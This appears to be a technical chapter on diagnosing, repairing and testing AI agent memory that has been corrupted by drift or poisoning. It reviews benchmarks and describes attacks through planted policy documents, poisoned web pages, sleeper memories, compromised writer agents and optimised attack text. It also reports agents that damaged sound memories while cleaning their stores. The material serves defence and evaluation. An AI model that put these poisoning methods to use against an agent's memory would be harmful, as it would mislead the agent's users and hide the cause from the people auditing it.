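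*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes revision from drift in the opinions of people who talk to an assistant over many sessions. In revision, new evidence changes the person's belief, while in drift the belief changes without new evidence because the assistant keeps nudging it. The same distinction applies to agent memory, where it depends on which new observations arrived between the old belief and the new one. A change from "sometimes late" to "often late" is a revision if the records agent logged 30 late deliveries out of 100 on a complete list, and drift if the wording changed during compaction and no new slips arrived.

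BeliefShift contains 2,400 series of 10 to 50 sessions about health, politics, personal values and products. Some sessions introduce new evidence and others only conversational pressure. One of its scores, the evidence sensitivity index, is the share of evidence sessions after which a model noticeably changes its estimate of the user's belief, minus the same share for pressure sessions. A model that changed its estimate after 80% of evidence sessions and 20% of pressure sessions would score 0.60. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and the small LLaMA-3 8B 0.19.

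Those models date from 2024. The benchmark's main conclusion is that models which follow real changes well resist drift poorly, but this is less secure than these scores. As printed, the formula for resistance to drift gives a perfect 1 whenever the user's true belief stays the same, however far the model's estimate moves. The true belief should stay the same in the pressure sessions, so the formula fails where it is most needed. The models also only read finished transcripts and estimated the user's views, so the test can't show that they nudged anyone.

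The distinction is unreliable when the evidence is selective. Each of Supplier A's 20 late deliveries is real evidence, so a memory updated after each one appears to be properly revised. The company therefore needs a fresh sample of deliveries that the agents did not select.

| Rate in memory | Rate in a fresh sample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | The memory has drifted |
| 30% | 30% | Supplier A has changed, and the old reference needs updating |
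| 10% | 30% | The memory is out of date |

A small sample can be enough to detect a large gap. If the company picks 50 recent deliveries at random from the full list and treats ten or more late ones as a sign of real change, it will confuse a late rate of 10% with one of 30.8% only about 3% of the time. Telling 10% from 12% with ordinary statistical confidence would take nearly 2,000 deliveries, which is worth doing only if a two-point difference would change a decision.

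The sample also needs fresh labels, because a checker who copied the records agent's verdicts on which deliveries were late would repeat its mistakes. Suppose the agent counts a lorry as late when it arrives on time but has to wait for a free dock. A checker who works from the promised and actual arrival times, without seeing the agent's verdict, will label that delivery as on time, and comparing the two labels will reveal the mistake.

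Sampling past deliveries can't help if the buying agent has stopped ordering from a supplier. At two orders a month, a sample of 50 would take more than two years to collect. The company can get the missing evidence through deliberate exploration, giving a small share of orders to suppliers that the agent would reject based on its memory. The company should choose these orders at random from those where a delay would do little harm. If the agent chose them, it might send Supplier A only the most difficult orders and so confirm its own belief. Supplier A should not know which orders are trials, since it could give them special treatment.

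### Expiry, reweighting and rebuilding

The right correction depends on how the memory drifted. Expiry dates work best for facts that go out of date, such as prices or a temporary plant closure, but they don't fix selective retention. If the records agent keeps skipping punctual deliveries, the new records will show the same 30.8% late rate as the expired ones. Expiry can even make the estimate worse after the buying agent has cut its orders. At two deliveries a month, a 90-day limit leaves only about six records, and two late deliveries among them would put Supplier A's late rate at 33%.

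It also matters when the clock starts. SSGM uses a decay function that Lam and colleagues take from earlier work:

*w* = exp(−(*τ*/*η*)^*κ*)

Here *w* is the entry's remaining weight, *τ* is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved it, and *η* and *κ* set the speed and shape of the decay. With *η* at 90 days and *κ* at 1, an entry falls below a weight of 0.5 after 62 days. But each retrieval resets *τ* to zero, so a false belief about Supplier A that the buying agent consults every week would never drop below about 0.92, while an accurate safety warning that nobody has needed for three months would disappear. For drift, *τ* should instead be the time since the entry was last independently confirmed.

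If the agent stored only a quarter of the punctual deliveries, reweighting keeps the records but counts each punctual one four times. The company can estimate the stored share from a sample. Suppose it checks 45 punctual deliveries at random and finds about a quarter of them in memory. The true share could plausibly be anywhere between 12% and 38%, which puts the corrected late rate between about 5% and 14%, so Supplier A stays below the 20% limit. Reweighting fails if the agent stored no punctual deliveries, because there are none to count more heavily.

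Rebuilding from raw records is the most thorough way to correct beliefs distorted by repeated rewriting. The company discards the drifted summary and has the model write a new one from the original slips, without seeing the old version. Before rebuilding, the company must change the retention rule or the compaction prompt, or the new memory will become skewed in the same way. If the carrier never sent records of the punctual arrivals, it must also get them from the warehouse beforehand.

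## Finding the responsible memory and repairing the store

A drift alarm identifies the belief to check, but many investigations start with less information. Suppose the buying agent has ordered steel from an expensive supplier for the third month running, and nobody knows why. The fault could lie in the agent's model, its instructions, the prices it looked up that day or its memory, and each needs a different repair.

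### When the model gets the blame

If a bad memory causes a failure and a company blames the model, it may retrain or replace the model and leave the memory in place. The new model then retrieves the same entry and makes the same mistake. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call this the Misattribution Gap. They report that an attribution system identified the model as the cause of all 64 failures they gave it, although a planted memory had caused every one.

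The failures came from a simulated reporting system in which three agents shared one store. One agent gathered data, one analysed it and one wrote the report. The store held 90 genuine background documents and one planted document that looked like a compliance policy. The planted document led the agents to put customer or patient identifiers into reports where privacy rules forbid them. AprielGuard, a filter trained to recognise memory poisoning, raised no alarm at any stage. The team ran each case with and without the planted document, so they knew what difference it made. (They call the attack "semantic norm drift", but a single planted document is not gradual drift.)

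They then applied three methods from Who&When, earlier research on tracing failures in groups of agents. One method attributed the failure to the model in all 64 cases. Another attributed it to the memory in 32 cases and to the model in the other 32, and the third returned "memory ambiguous" every time. Only one of the three methods therefore produced the headline result. Ahad and colleagues count the ambiguous answers as failures because they expect a company to retrain the model anyway, but such an answer could equally lead someone to inspect the memory.

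The paper also claims that these failures are harder to attribute than ordinary ones, for which Who&When's accuracy was 53.5%. At that accuracy, the method that got 32 right would have got about 34, so the comparison rests on a difference of about two cases.

The most ambitious claim is a proof that no audit of the model can distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model, meaning one that training has left inclined to misbehave. The proof compares a sound model that reads the planted document with a misaligned model that breaks the rule equally often but whose clean memory has harmless filler in place of that document. According to the proof, no field in the logs would reveal the difference, but the logs it describes include the text each agent retrieved, which would differ between the two. In 59 of 65 cases, the agent's written reasoning also cited the planted document as its authority.

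Testing the model without the store would also separate the two cases, because the sound model would stop breaking the rule and the misaligned one would continue. The argument does hold for an auditor who sees only the finished reports and the filters' verdicts.

It is unclear how often companies make this mistake. Ahad and colleagues cite Microsoft's report on recommendation poisoning as evidence that 31 organisations keep retraining to no effect, but elsewhere they describe the same 31 as the companies that were planting the memories.

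### An order for the investigation

The company should first stop all writes to the store, because ordinary work can overwrite the evidence. It should then copy the store, the search index, the prompts, the model version and the tool responses from the failed session. It needs the memory as the agent read it, which may differ from what the store held at the time of the order. *MemSecBench* describes how, in HERMES for example, changes to memory don't reach the agent until the next session.

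The investigator should next replay the failed task several times with the memory and several times without it. The replays should use the saved tool responses, since current prices could change the result, and they must not be able to place real orders or write to the real store. If the buying agent still avoids Supplier A with an empty memory, the cause is probably the model, its instructions or that day's data. If it returns to Supplier A, the memory contributed. The investigator should check each replay for the original mistake, because an agent without its memory may fail for a new reason, such as not knowing which suppliers the company has approved.

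If the memory contributed, the investigator can remove one entry at a time. Counterfactual Composition Testing, Ahad and colleagues' version of this method, first runs the task three times and continues only if most runs show the harm. It then removes entries in turn, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and runs the task three more times after each removal. It attributes the harm to the first entry whose removal stops it in most runs.

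This method found the planted document in 21 of 24 cases with reproducible harm and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases. In the three cases it missed, one model kept adding patient identifiers after the document had been removed. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had built up over earlier sessions.

The results come from the sixth run of the experiment. After earlier runs missed its targets or gave unstable results, the team added repeat trials for some models and replaced one test entry. Two of the earlier runs each had a false alarm. Even if the real false-alarm rate were 10%, there would be a 23% chance of seeing no false alarms in 14 cases.

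Removing each of the 91 documents in turn, with three runs per document, would take 273 runs, plus three for the initial check. But a document that no agent retrieved can't have influenced the report directly. Three agents that retrieve three documents each can retrieve at most nine different documents, so testing only those cuts the total to 30 runs, including the initial check.

Three runs per entry are enough only when the mistake is almost certain to recur. Suppose it occurs in 80% of runs. If the investigator removes a harmless entry, the mistake still has about a 10% chance of being absent from most of the three runs. With eight harmless entries to test, the chance of wrongly blaming at least one is about 58%. That chance falls to about 5% if the investigator uses ten runs per entry and blames an entry only when the mistake appears in fewer than half of them.

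### When several entries support the same belief

Removing one entry at a time identifies the responsible memory when the mistake depends on a single entry. If an attacker has stored the claim about Supplier A in three separate notes, removing one leaves two that can still steer the agent, so each note looks harmless in the test.

The investigator can find such notes by starting from an empty memory and adding one entry at a time, since each note can cause the mistake by itself. The two notes about the closed port do harm only together, so finding them requires removing entries one at a time instead. Removing either note prevents the false inference. It is worth running both tests and continuing after the first hit, because a search that stops there would leave the other port note in the store, where it could combine with a later entry.

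Ahad and colleagues suggest testing combinations of entries when several are jointly responsible. The number of combinations roughly doubles with each extra entry. Nine retrieved entries have 511 combinations, which is barely manageable, but 91 documents have more than 10²⁷.

Both tests fail on gradual drift because each record has so little effect. With 20 late deliveries among 65 records, the company would have to remove nine late ones before Supplier A's remembered late-delivery rate fell below the 20% limit. There are 167,960 ways to choose those nine from the 20.

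It is quicker to replay the task without whole groups of entries that share a writer, source, week or kind of event. For Supplier A, the investigator can replace all 65 delivery notes with the true count of 20 late deliveries out of 200. If the buying agent then returns to Supplier A, the notes together gave it a false impression, even though each one is true.

### From the entries to the route

Once the replays have pointed to an entry or a group of entries, provenance shows who wrote it and what the writer had read. Together, the replays and provenance usually narrow down which route the corruption took.

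| What the replays and records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The mistake continues with an empty memory | The model, its instructions or the current data |
| One entry matters, and nothing its writer had read supports it | A direct write, or a claim that the writing agent invented |
| One entry matters, and a page or email its writer had read makes the same claim | A summarised tool response |
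| Several entries matter, and their claims are false | Several planted entries, or copies of one |
| Only a large group matters, and every entry in it is true | Gradual drift |

Session records can help distinguish a direct write from an invention. An invented claim comes from a model session with a prompt and an output, whereas someone with stolen credentials may have written to the store without running the model. But an attacker who controls the running agent also leaves a session, so a missing session is much stronger evidence of a direct write than an ordinary-looking session is of an invention.

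If provenance is incomplete, the investigator can look for unusual patterns across entries. Ahad and colleagues checked how widely the agents retrieved each document. The 18 planted documents they checked came up for different agents' queries, while each of eight genuine documents came up for at most one kind of query. A genuine rule that applies to the whole company would also come up widely, so wide retrieval is a reason to examine a document early but not proof that somebody planted it. An attacker can avoid the check by planting several documents, each aimed at one agent.

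### How DriftGuard predicts the result of a replay

An investigator can spend hours on replays, which is too long for an agent that is about to place an order. Pan and colleagues built DriftGuard, which runs its replays in advance and trains a model to predict their results. Despite its name, it is designed to detect single memories that divert an agent, not gradual drift.

To collect training data, Pan and colleagues save the agent's state just before an action. They let the agent continue from there with all its retrieved memories, then return to the saved state and let it continue with one memory neutralised. To neutralise a memory, a language model rewrites it to remove harmful instructions and keep the useful facts. Deleting the memory could let the search retrieve a different one in its place. Both runs start with the same tools, environment and random seed, so a difference between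 them should come from the rewritten memory.

The two runs are then compared on four events, each of which either happens or doesn't:

| Event | Neutralising the memory... |
|---|---|
| Action change | changes the agent's next tool, the details it passes to the tool, or the order of its calls |
| Attack removal | stops an attack that had succeeded |
| Violation removal | stops a breach of policy that had taken place |
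| Task recovery | lets the agent complete a legitimate task that it had failed |

Pan and colleagues repeat each pair three times and take the majority result for each event. In their example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories before making a payment. One looks routine but supplies an attacker's payment address, and only neutralising that memory stops the leak. A suspicious-looking memory among the five has no effect.

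The prediction model is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four outputs, one for each event. It receives the task, the steps so far, the memory under test and the other retrieved memories, but not the agent's next action or anything after it. The memory's risk is the highest of the four predicted probabilities. If the risk reaches a set threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent acts.

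The table shows accuracy for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, with the alarm set to flag 10% of harmless memories. The last column is calculated from the others. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Memories that divert the agent | Caught by DriftGuard | Caught by Claude Opus 5, given examples | DriftGuard alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4 | 66.8 | 53.2 | 31 |
| AgentPoison | 10.6 | 72.6 | 56.2 | 46 |
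| MPBench | 4.1 | 55.2 | 39.8 | 19 |

About 41 out of 1,000 retrieved memories in MPBench divert the agent. DriftGuard would catch 23 of them and also flag 96 harmless ones. The training and test cases came from the same benchmarks, so DriftGuard could be less accurate against unfamiliar attacks.

Pan and colleagues also tested DriftGuard against three kinds of attack on three other benchmarks. The attacks succeeded in 20% to 77% of cases without a defence and in 3% to 6% with DriftGuard. The largest change was for sleeper memories on Mem2ActBench, which tests whether agents use their memories correctly when calling tools. Attack success there fell from 77.4% to 3.3%, and task success rose from 11.5% to 56.1%.

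Much of this benefit probably comes from the rewriting. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged the memories itself and used the same rewriting method, attacks succeeded 9% to 20% of the time. But DriftGuard added only 1.5 seconds and 986 tokens to each task, while using GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge added 8.5 seconds and 3,127 tokens. Replaying the task for every memory took roughly 20 times as long as DriftGuard. These figures exclude the replays that produced the training data.

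The main results all come from poisoned memories, so they don't measure how much rewriting harms task performance when nobody is attacking. The thresholds for rewriting a memory were low. On Mem2ActBench, a predicted risk of 3.3% was enough. When Pan and colleagues lowered the threshold almost to zero, the system rewrote nearly everything and task success collapsed.

DriftGuard may also miss the plain note about Supplier A. The rewriting model looks for harmful instructions, unsafe recommendations and hidden triggers. "Supplier A misses its deadlines" contains none of these, so the model could keep it as a useful fact. Pan and colleagues discard pairs in which the rewriting fails to remove the suspected cause, so plain false statements may be rare in the training data. A human investigator can avoid this problem by replacing the note with "No information about Supplier A's deliveries" before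 the replay.

### MemAudit's search after the harm

*MemAudit* (2026) investigates a harmful event after it happens, so it has time for a slower search. As Pan and colleagues describe it, the method combines an estimate of each memory's influence on the event with a graph of how consistent the memories are with one another, then ranks the memories by how suspicious they are.

On question answering, deleting memories according to this ranking cut attack success from 70% to 0% with GPT-4o, from 50% to 0% with GPT-4o-mini and from 70% to 10% with DeepSeek. On RAP, the other agent tested, attack success fell to 0% with all three models. Deleting memories at random, by how often the agent retrieved them, or by whether they contradicted their nearest neighbours reduced attack success only partially.

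These rates are all multiples of 10%, so each may rest on as few as ten cases. Zero successes in ten attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about 25%. The attack success rate also doesn't measure how many sound memories the audit deleted.

*MemAudit* suits an investigation better than DriftGuard because it can use the outcome as evidence, whereas DriftGuard has to decide before the agent acts. Pan and colleagues did not test *MemAudit*, so there is no direct comparison of accuracy. The consistency graph would probably add little for gradual drift, since Supplier A's late deliveries don't contradict its punctual ones.

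### Removing the bad meaning and keeping the rest

Some companies will ask the agent to clean its own memory. *MemSecBench* tests this with 310 cases on 24 combinations of two agents, four memory systems and three models. After an attack has got into the memory, the agent receives a neutral request for a security check. The request doesn't identify the bad entry, and it forbids clearing the whole store. The agent has to compare its memory with authoritative files, delete or correct only what is unsafe, and search again to confirm the repair.

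A judge model then compares the store before and after the repair. The harmful meaning must be gone from the final store, including any paraphrase of it, and every sound memory on the case's list must still be there. Neither an agent's claim that it deleted something nor a call to the delete function counts as proof.

On average, the agents removed the harmful meaning in 86.3% of cases and kept all the required sound memories in 62.5%, but they did both in only 56.1%. In about 30% of cases, they removed the attack but also damaged sound memories. A team that checked only whether the bad entry was gone would have recorded these repairs as successes.

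Results varied widely between agents even when the model and memory system were the same. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, OpenClaw made a complete repair in 93.3% of cases and HERMES in 24.0%. Each agent connects to A-MEM through its own software, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the reason for the difference. Each case ran once per combination, and the judge agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time, so smaller differences are less reliable.

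A company can reduce the damage by having a person approve the list of entries to delete, then having software delete them by identifier. Before the deletion, it should also write down which nearby entries must survive, and afterwards check that they are still there.

### Repairing a small lineage

Suppose the replays have identified a summary of a rival's web page as the responsible memory. The shared memory contains two entries derived from that summary, and an employee has independently confirmed part of the summary by phone.

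| Entry | Where it came from | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Supplier A let down three customers last year and has closed its northern depot" | The rival's web page | Quarantined and kept as evidence |
| 2. "Supplier A has the cheapest steel but is unreliable" | Entry 1 and Supplier A's price list | Quarantined, then rebuilt from the price list and delivery slips |
| 3. "Allow Supplier A an extra day because its northern depot has closed" | Entry 1 | Quarantined, then rebuilt from entry 4 |
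| 4. "Supplier A's office says the northern depot has closed and deliveries take a day longer" | An employee's phone call | Kept |

The company should quarantine entries 1, 2 and 3 together. If it removed only entry 1, the buying agent would still read in entry 2 that Supplier A is unreliable. A later summary could then repeat the claim without any link to the web page.

Quarantine is better than deletion here because entries 2 and 3 both contain something true. The price in entry 2 came from the supplier's own list, and the employee's call supports the delay in entry 3.

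Entry 4 can stay only if it is independent, meaning the employee learned about the depot from Supplier A's office and didn't copy the answer from shared memory. If the buying agent had read entry 3 and then stored "depot closure confirmed", that note would be another descendant of the web page and would belong in quarantine too. The phone call confirms nothing about the three customers, so it doesn't support that part of entry 1.

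The model then rebuilds entries 2 and 3 without seeing the old versions. Entry 2 becomes "Supplier A has the cheapest steel; 20 of its last 200 deliveries to us were late". Its recorded parents are now the price list and the delivery slips. Entry 3 can keep its wording, but its parent is now entry 4. Neither new entry depends on entry 1 any more, so neither should inherit its low trust.

Links between entries may be incomplete, so the company should also search for other versions of the claim, including in the agents' private notes. It should restart any session that loaded the old memory. It should also block the research agent from the rival's page, or the agent may store the same claim on its next visit.

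Finally, the company replays the original steel order to check that the buying agent considers Supplier A again and still allows the extra day. The company should also review the orders the agent placed while relying on entries 1 to 3, since repairing the memory doesn't cancel them.

### Rolling back to a snapshot

Rolling back replaces the whole store with an earlier copy. It makes sense when there are too many bad entries to trace and the company knows when the corruption began. Suppose an attacker stole the research agent's credentials on 3 May and the company discovers this on 10 May. By then the store has 400 new entries, 300 of them under the research agent's name. The company can restore the copy from 2 May and add back the other 100 entries after checking that none of them depends on the 300.

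A clean snapshot must date from before the first bad entry arrived. The buying agent may not have used that entry until three weeks later, in which case a snapshot from the day before the bad order would already contain it. If an entry lay unused for 45 days, a company that keeps snapshots for 30 days will have no clean copy.

Rolling back also undoes good changes. A safety recall recorded on 5 May disappears unless somebody adds it back, and an entry deleted on 4 May returns. The company should therefore keep the frozen store and compare it with the restored one. The snapshot must also cover whatever the memory system uses for retrieval. *MemSecBench* rebuilds OpenClaw's search index after restoring its files. One version of the memory system Mem0 also needs the links between its entries and the names they mention.

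Restoring an older snapshot often can't repair slow drift, because no snapshot predates the error. The records agent's notes have been skewed since its first day, so restoring an older snapshot would lose records and keep the error.

Even when it is known when the drift began, rolling back can discard far more correct records than wrong ones. In the earlier example of the faulty tracking feed, the memory contains 28 wrong records out of 700 when the alarm sounds in week 7. Rolling back to the start would remove those 28 but also the 672 correct ones. Checking all 700 against the warehouse's delivery slips would correct the errors and keep the rest.

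## Testing the defences against each route

Repairing a memory does not protect it from the next attack, so the company should attack a copy of its own system before relying on any defence. The copy needs the same models, prompts and memory software as the real agents, but it must not be able to place real orders.

### Measuring each stage over many sessions

Suppose the research agent reads the rival's page and the buying agent still orders from Supplier A. A filter may have kept the claim out of memory, the search may have missed it, or the model may have read it without acting on it. If the claim is in memory and the search merely missed it, a change to the search settings could bring it up months later. The test therefore has to record separately whether the claim was stored, how often it was retrieved, and whether it changed the agent's behaviour.

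Attacks also fail at different stages. In *MemSecBench*, the largest drop came after retrieval, with agents recalling the malicious content in 76.1% of cases but adopting it in only 53.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, stored so few of the false memories about actions that only about 15 cases would have been left for testing the later stages, so Pulipaka and colleagues placed the memories in the store themselves. The company can do the same, but it should also run the whole attack, because the entry an agent writes may differ from the one a tester would plant.

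A test that ends with the first session can't detect harm that a corrupted memory causes later. Dash and colleagues point out that earlier prompt-injection benchmarks miss such cases because they measure harm only in the session where the agent reads the hostile text.

The agent's final answer is also a poor measure of its behaviour, because an agent can leave a password out of its reply and still copy it into a file. For its tool-using agents, *Remembering More, Risking More* put unique marker strings in credential files, then searched their replies, the files they wrote and the logs of their tool calls. For the buying agent, the equivalent evidence is the order it tried to place.

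### MemoryDojo

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) traced a single poisoned tool response through 155 trajectories. Each trajectory is a series of 3 to 60 sessions, with one task per session. The tasks cover office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. Of the trajectories, 93 stay within one domain, 31 mix all four, and 31 repeat the mixed series after a long history of harmless conversations. The agent reads its memory before each session and writes to it afterwards. The attacker's text normally appears in the first session alone, so it can affect later sessions only through memory.

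The table shows the results for the 93 single-domain trajectories with GPT-5.6-Luna. "Retrieved" is the share of later tasks for which the memory returned some of the attacker's content. "Tasks affected" is the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, and "runs affected" is the share of runs in which this happened at least once. Each cell gives two percentages, the first for ordinary attack text and the second for text that Yang and colleagues had optimised for that memory system.

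| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92 / 97.85 | 89.84 / 93.37 | 21.02 / 44.01 | 45.70 / 70.97 |
| Graphiti | 98.39 / 100.00 | 33.43 / 30.61 | 7.76 / 9.31 | 24.73 / 30.11 |
| Letta | 98.92 / 95.70 | 64.88 / 72.21 | 15.30 / 46.26 | 16.67 / 50.54 |
| Mem0 | 60.75 / 77.42 | 56.70 / 71.65 | 7.90 / 21.02 | 14.52 / 39.78 |
| Memora | 97.85 / 98.92 | 86.18 / 92.81 | 20.38 / 29.76 | 38.71 / 66.67 |

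With ordinary text, four of the systems stored the content in nearly every run, but the share of tasks affected ranged from about 8% to 21%. Much of the difference came from retrieval. Graphiti keeps the full text of each session, but its search returns only short facts drawn from it. In one banking run, the store held the attacker's text word for word, but none of the returned facts included it. A company that later changed the search to return full sessions could expose its agents to that text.

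The two systems also rank differently on the two behavioural measures. Letta had fewer affected runs than Graphiti but about twice as many affected tasks, so an attack that worked on Letta usually kept working. A company that can stop an agent after its first bad order would care more about the number of runs, while one that may not notice bad orders for months would care more about the number of tasks.

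In every system, optimising the text increased the share of later tasks in which it changed the agent's behaviour, by between 2 and 31 percentage points. On Letta, this share tripled even though storage fell slightly. On Mem0, the optimised text was less likely to change behaviour in the first session (9.68% of runs, down from 20.97%) but affected far more of the later tasks, so a single-session test would have made the more harmful text look safer.

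A long history of harmless conversations weakened the attack. Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 earlier conversations into the memory before starting the mixed-domain tasks. The table compares these runs with runs of the same tasks without that history.

| Memory system | Retrieved, no history (%) | Retrieved, with history (%) | Tasks affected, no history (%) | Tasks affected, with history (%) |
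|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99 | 37.98 | 8.24 | 4.66 |
| Graphiti | 13.17 | 5.32 | 2.73 | 1.54 |
| Letta | 55.66 | 7.94 | 14.29 | 0.00 |
| Mem0 | 38.02 | 19.38 | 6.43 | 2.58 |
| Memora | 74.42 | 44.18 | 8.44 | 5.32 |

Storage hardly changed, so the history seems to have helped mainly by competing with the attacker's content at retrieval. The protection was partial, and the attack still affected 45.16% of runs on Memora at least once. Letta's zero may also overstate the protection, because Yang and colleagues optimised their text on agents that began with an empty memory. A history of work tasks gave less consistent protection than a history of conversations. When the poisoned response arrived halfway through a single-domain run, the share of affected tasks fell on four systems but rose on Mem0, from 21.02% to 25.00%.

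The attacker's content also spread into new entries on all five systems. With ordinary text, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained the content included a later copy, depending on the system. With optimised text, 37% to 63% did. The software left retrieved memories out of each session's record, so the copies probably came from what the agent said and did, or from the memory system rewriting its own entries. On Graphiti, 17.51% of these retrievals with optimised text contained only copies, so deleting the original entry would not have prevented them. A tester should therefore search the whole store for the false claim, including paraphrases, at the end of each run.

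MemoryDojo compares complete memory systems, which return different amounts of text, so it can't show which design choice makes one safer than another. GPT-5.6-Luna was also used to judge whether the memories of agents running on it contained the attacker's content. Most of the attacks try to cause an openly wrong action, such as sending a specified email or transferring $10 to a given account. The travel attack, which gets the agent to recommend a particular hotel, is closer to the Supplier A case. Yang and colleagues tested no defences, so a company can use their figures as a baseline for its own.

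### A writer that turns bad

The first test should begin with a period of honest work, because an attacker who steals the research agent's credentials also takes over its good record. Bhardwaj's sleeper test begins this way too, but its agent is easy to catch because it keeps contradicting known facts. The company should also test a single false note about a new supplier, and a pair of notes that mislead only when combined. The tester writes these notes directly to the store under the research agent's account, so that filters on web pages and emails can't block them.

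Some of the bad notes should come from tasks that succeed. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent with ordinary rights adds misleading guidance while its team completes a task correctly. The team then reuses its record of the task as proven experience. The same guidance was far less effective when the agent presented it directly. A defence that increases trust in every note from a successful task would make this attack more effective.

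The defence must also work without being given the attacker's identity. In one of their benchmark settings, Xiong and colleagues set some of MAPLE-Guard's risk data according to which agents they had chosen as attackers. They acknowledge that a deployed guard could not infer this by itself. The company's tester should give the defence only the records it would have in normal use.

The control is a research agent that stays honest and reports something surprising, such as a strike at Supplier A. If the defence blocks this agent too, it is reacting to surprise rather than dishonesty.

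### Obvious and plausible tool responses

For the second route, the research agent should fetch each poisoned page or email with its normal tools, finish its session and let compaction run. The buying agent then starts a new session and receives an ordinary order for steel. Later sessions should mix related and unrelated requests in roughly the proportions the company sees.

Half of the poisoned pages should contain obvious commands and half should contain plausible false statements. The company should report the two results separately, because detectors that catch most commands can miss nearly all plausible false statements. A defence that stops every command but no false statements would score 50% overall, even though it fails against the kind of page that a rival is most likely to publish.

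Each false statement in the test needs a true counterpart in the same words. For example, one page could falsely say that Supplier A misses its deadlines, and another could accurately say the same of Supplier B. A defence that rejects both pages blocks criticism of suppliers even when it is true, and the buying agent will keep ordering from Supplier B.

### A long stream of true but skewed records

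The third test uses only true records. The tester simulates a year of deliveries by a supplier that is late 10% of the time, then sends the records agent every late delivery but only a quarter of the punctual ones. In a second version, the tester sends the complete list and lets the records agent choose which deliveries to keep, which tests its retention policy. In both versions, the buying agent's orders should determine how many deliveries come next, or the test will miss the feedback that keeps a false belief in place.

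The company could repeat its fixed set of questions about suppliers after each simulated week, using a method similar to that in *TAME* (2026). That paper's benchmark, Trust-Memevo, gives agents a series of harmless tasks in maths, science, coding and tool use, and repeats a separate set of trustworthiness tests as their memories grow. The agents became less trustworthy even though nobody attacked them.

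A fair comparison has to separate the effect of skewed records from the effect of having too few. For the control, the tester sends the same number of records but picks them at random, so that about 10% are late. If the buying agent does badly with both sets, it has too few records, and correcting for skew won't help. In a second control, the supplier's true late rate rises to 30%, because a defence could pass the first test by keeping the remembered rate at 10% even when the supplier's performance changes.

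| Test | Passes if | Benign control | Measure of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer that turns bad | The false notes cause no wrong order; the company also reports how many notes became readable before a block | An honest writer with surprising news keeps its access | Share of true notes that reach the buying agent, and the delay |
| Poisoned tool responses | Neither commands nor false statements cause a wrong order, counted separately | True pages with the same wording | Share of true facts from outside that the buying agent later uses correctly |
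| Skewed stream | The buying agent makes the same choice as one that has the full delivery count, or an alarm stops the order first | A random selection of the same size; a supplier that really gets worse | Cost and punctuality of orders, and the time taken to notice a real change |

A stored false claim does not by itself mean the defences failed the first two tests, since it may be in quarantine. The company should still count such claims, because someone could release one by mistake. It should also run every attack with the defences switched off. If the undefended agents place no wrong orders either, the attack was too weak to test the defences.

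### Which routes existing benchmarks cover

*AgentLAB*, by Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), has 644 attack cases in 28 simulated environments. In its memory-poisoning cases, hidden text in emails, code or product pages enters the agent's memory as a supposed user preference. The agent later treats that preference as a reason to carry out a request it would normally refuse. These attacks succeeded in 34.6% to 67.3% of cases, depending on the model. Claude 4.5 resisted every attempt to add a hidden task to the user's request, but 38.8% of the memory attacks on it succeeded, so a model's resistance to ordinary injection doesn't show that its memory is safe.

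Jiang and colleagues also found that which of two simple defences worked better depended on the model. Repeating the user's request in every round cut the success rate of memory attacks on Claude 4.5 to 8.1%, while a detector for malicious instructions cut it only to 32.7%. On GPT-4o, where 63.3% of attacks succeeded without either defence, the detector cut the rate to 31.6% and repeating the request cut it only to 56.8%.

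In AgentLAB's "objective drifting" test, an attacker plants text in successive web pages to move a shopping agent away from the user's goal, for example from low prices to a certain brand. Despite its name, the test doesn't cover gradual drift, because the attack needs neither long-term memory nor a skewed set of true records.

The next table shows how far the main benchmarks and experiments cover the three routes.

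| Benchmark or experiment | Writer that turns bad | Poisoned tool response | True but skewed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryDojo | No | Yes, over up to 60 sessions | No |
| AgentLAB | No | Yes | No |
| MPBench | No | Yes, both commands and false facts | No |
| *MemSecBench* | No | Yes, along with harmful user input | No |
| AgentCanary's memory tasks | Only the harm after storage | Only the harm after storage | No |
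| Bhardwaj's sleeper test | Yes | No | No |
| Xiong and colleagues' tests | Yes | Partly, through injection attacks | No |
| MemPoison, by Gao and colleagues | Yes, as entries from other agents | Yes | No |
| Trust-Memevo | No | No | Partly: long harmless streams without deliberate skew |
| MemEvoBench | No | Partly, through prepared memories and noisy tools | Partly, through three rounds of biased feedback |

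None of them runs all three routes against the same system. MemEvoBench comes closest, but it has no compromised writer and no long stream of true records.

A defence against one route may worsen another, so separate tests on different systems can't fill this gap. For example, a contradiction check can cause drift, which the company would see only if it ran the skewed-stream test with the check switched on.

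### How many trials are enough

A defence that stops all of its first 20 attacks may still fail fairly often. If the true success rate of an attack is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For 300 trials it is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If the true success rate were above 1%, 300 trials would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. When no trials succeed, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this 95% upper limit on the true rate.

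| Independent trials, no successes | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One success in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. The company needs 300 trials for each claim, because 300 attacks divided equally among a bad writer, commands and false statements would leave a bound of 3% for each, even if none succeeded. If it changes the defence after a failure, it should use new cases for the next count, since the old ones have shaped the defence.

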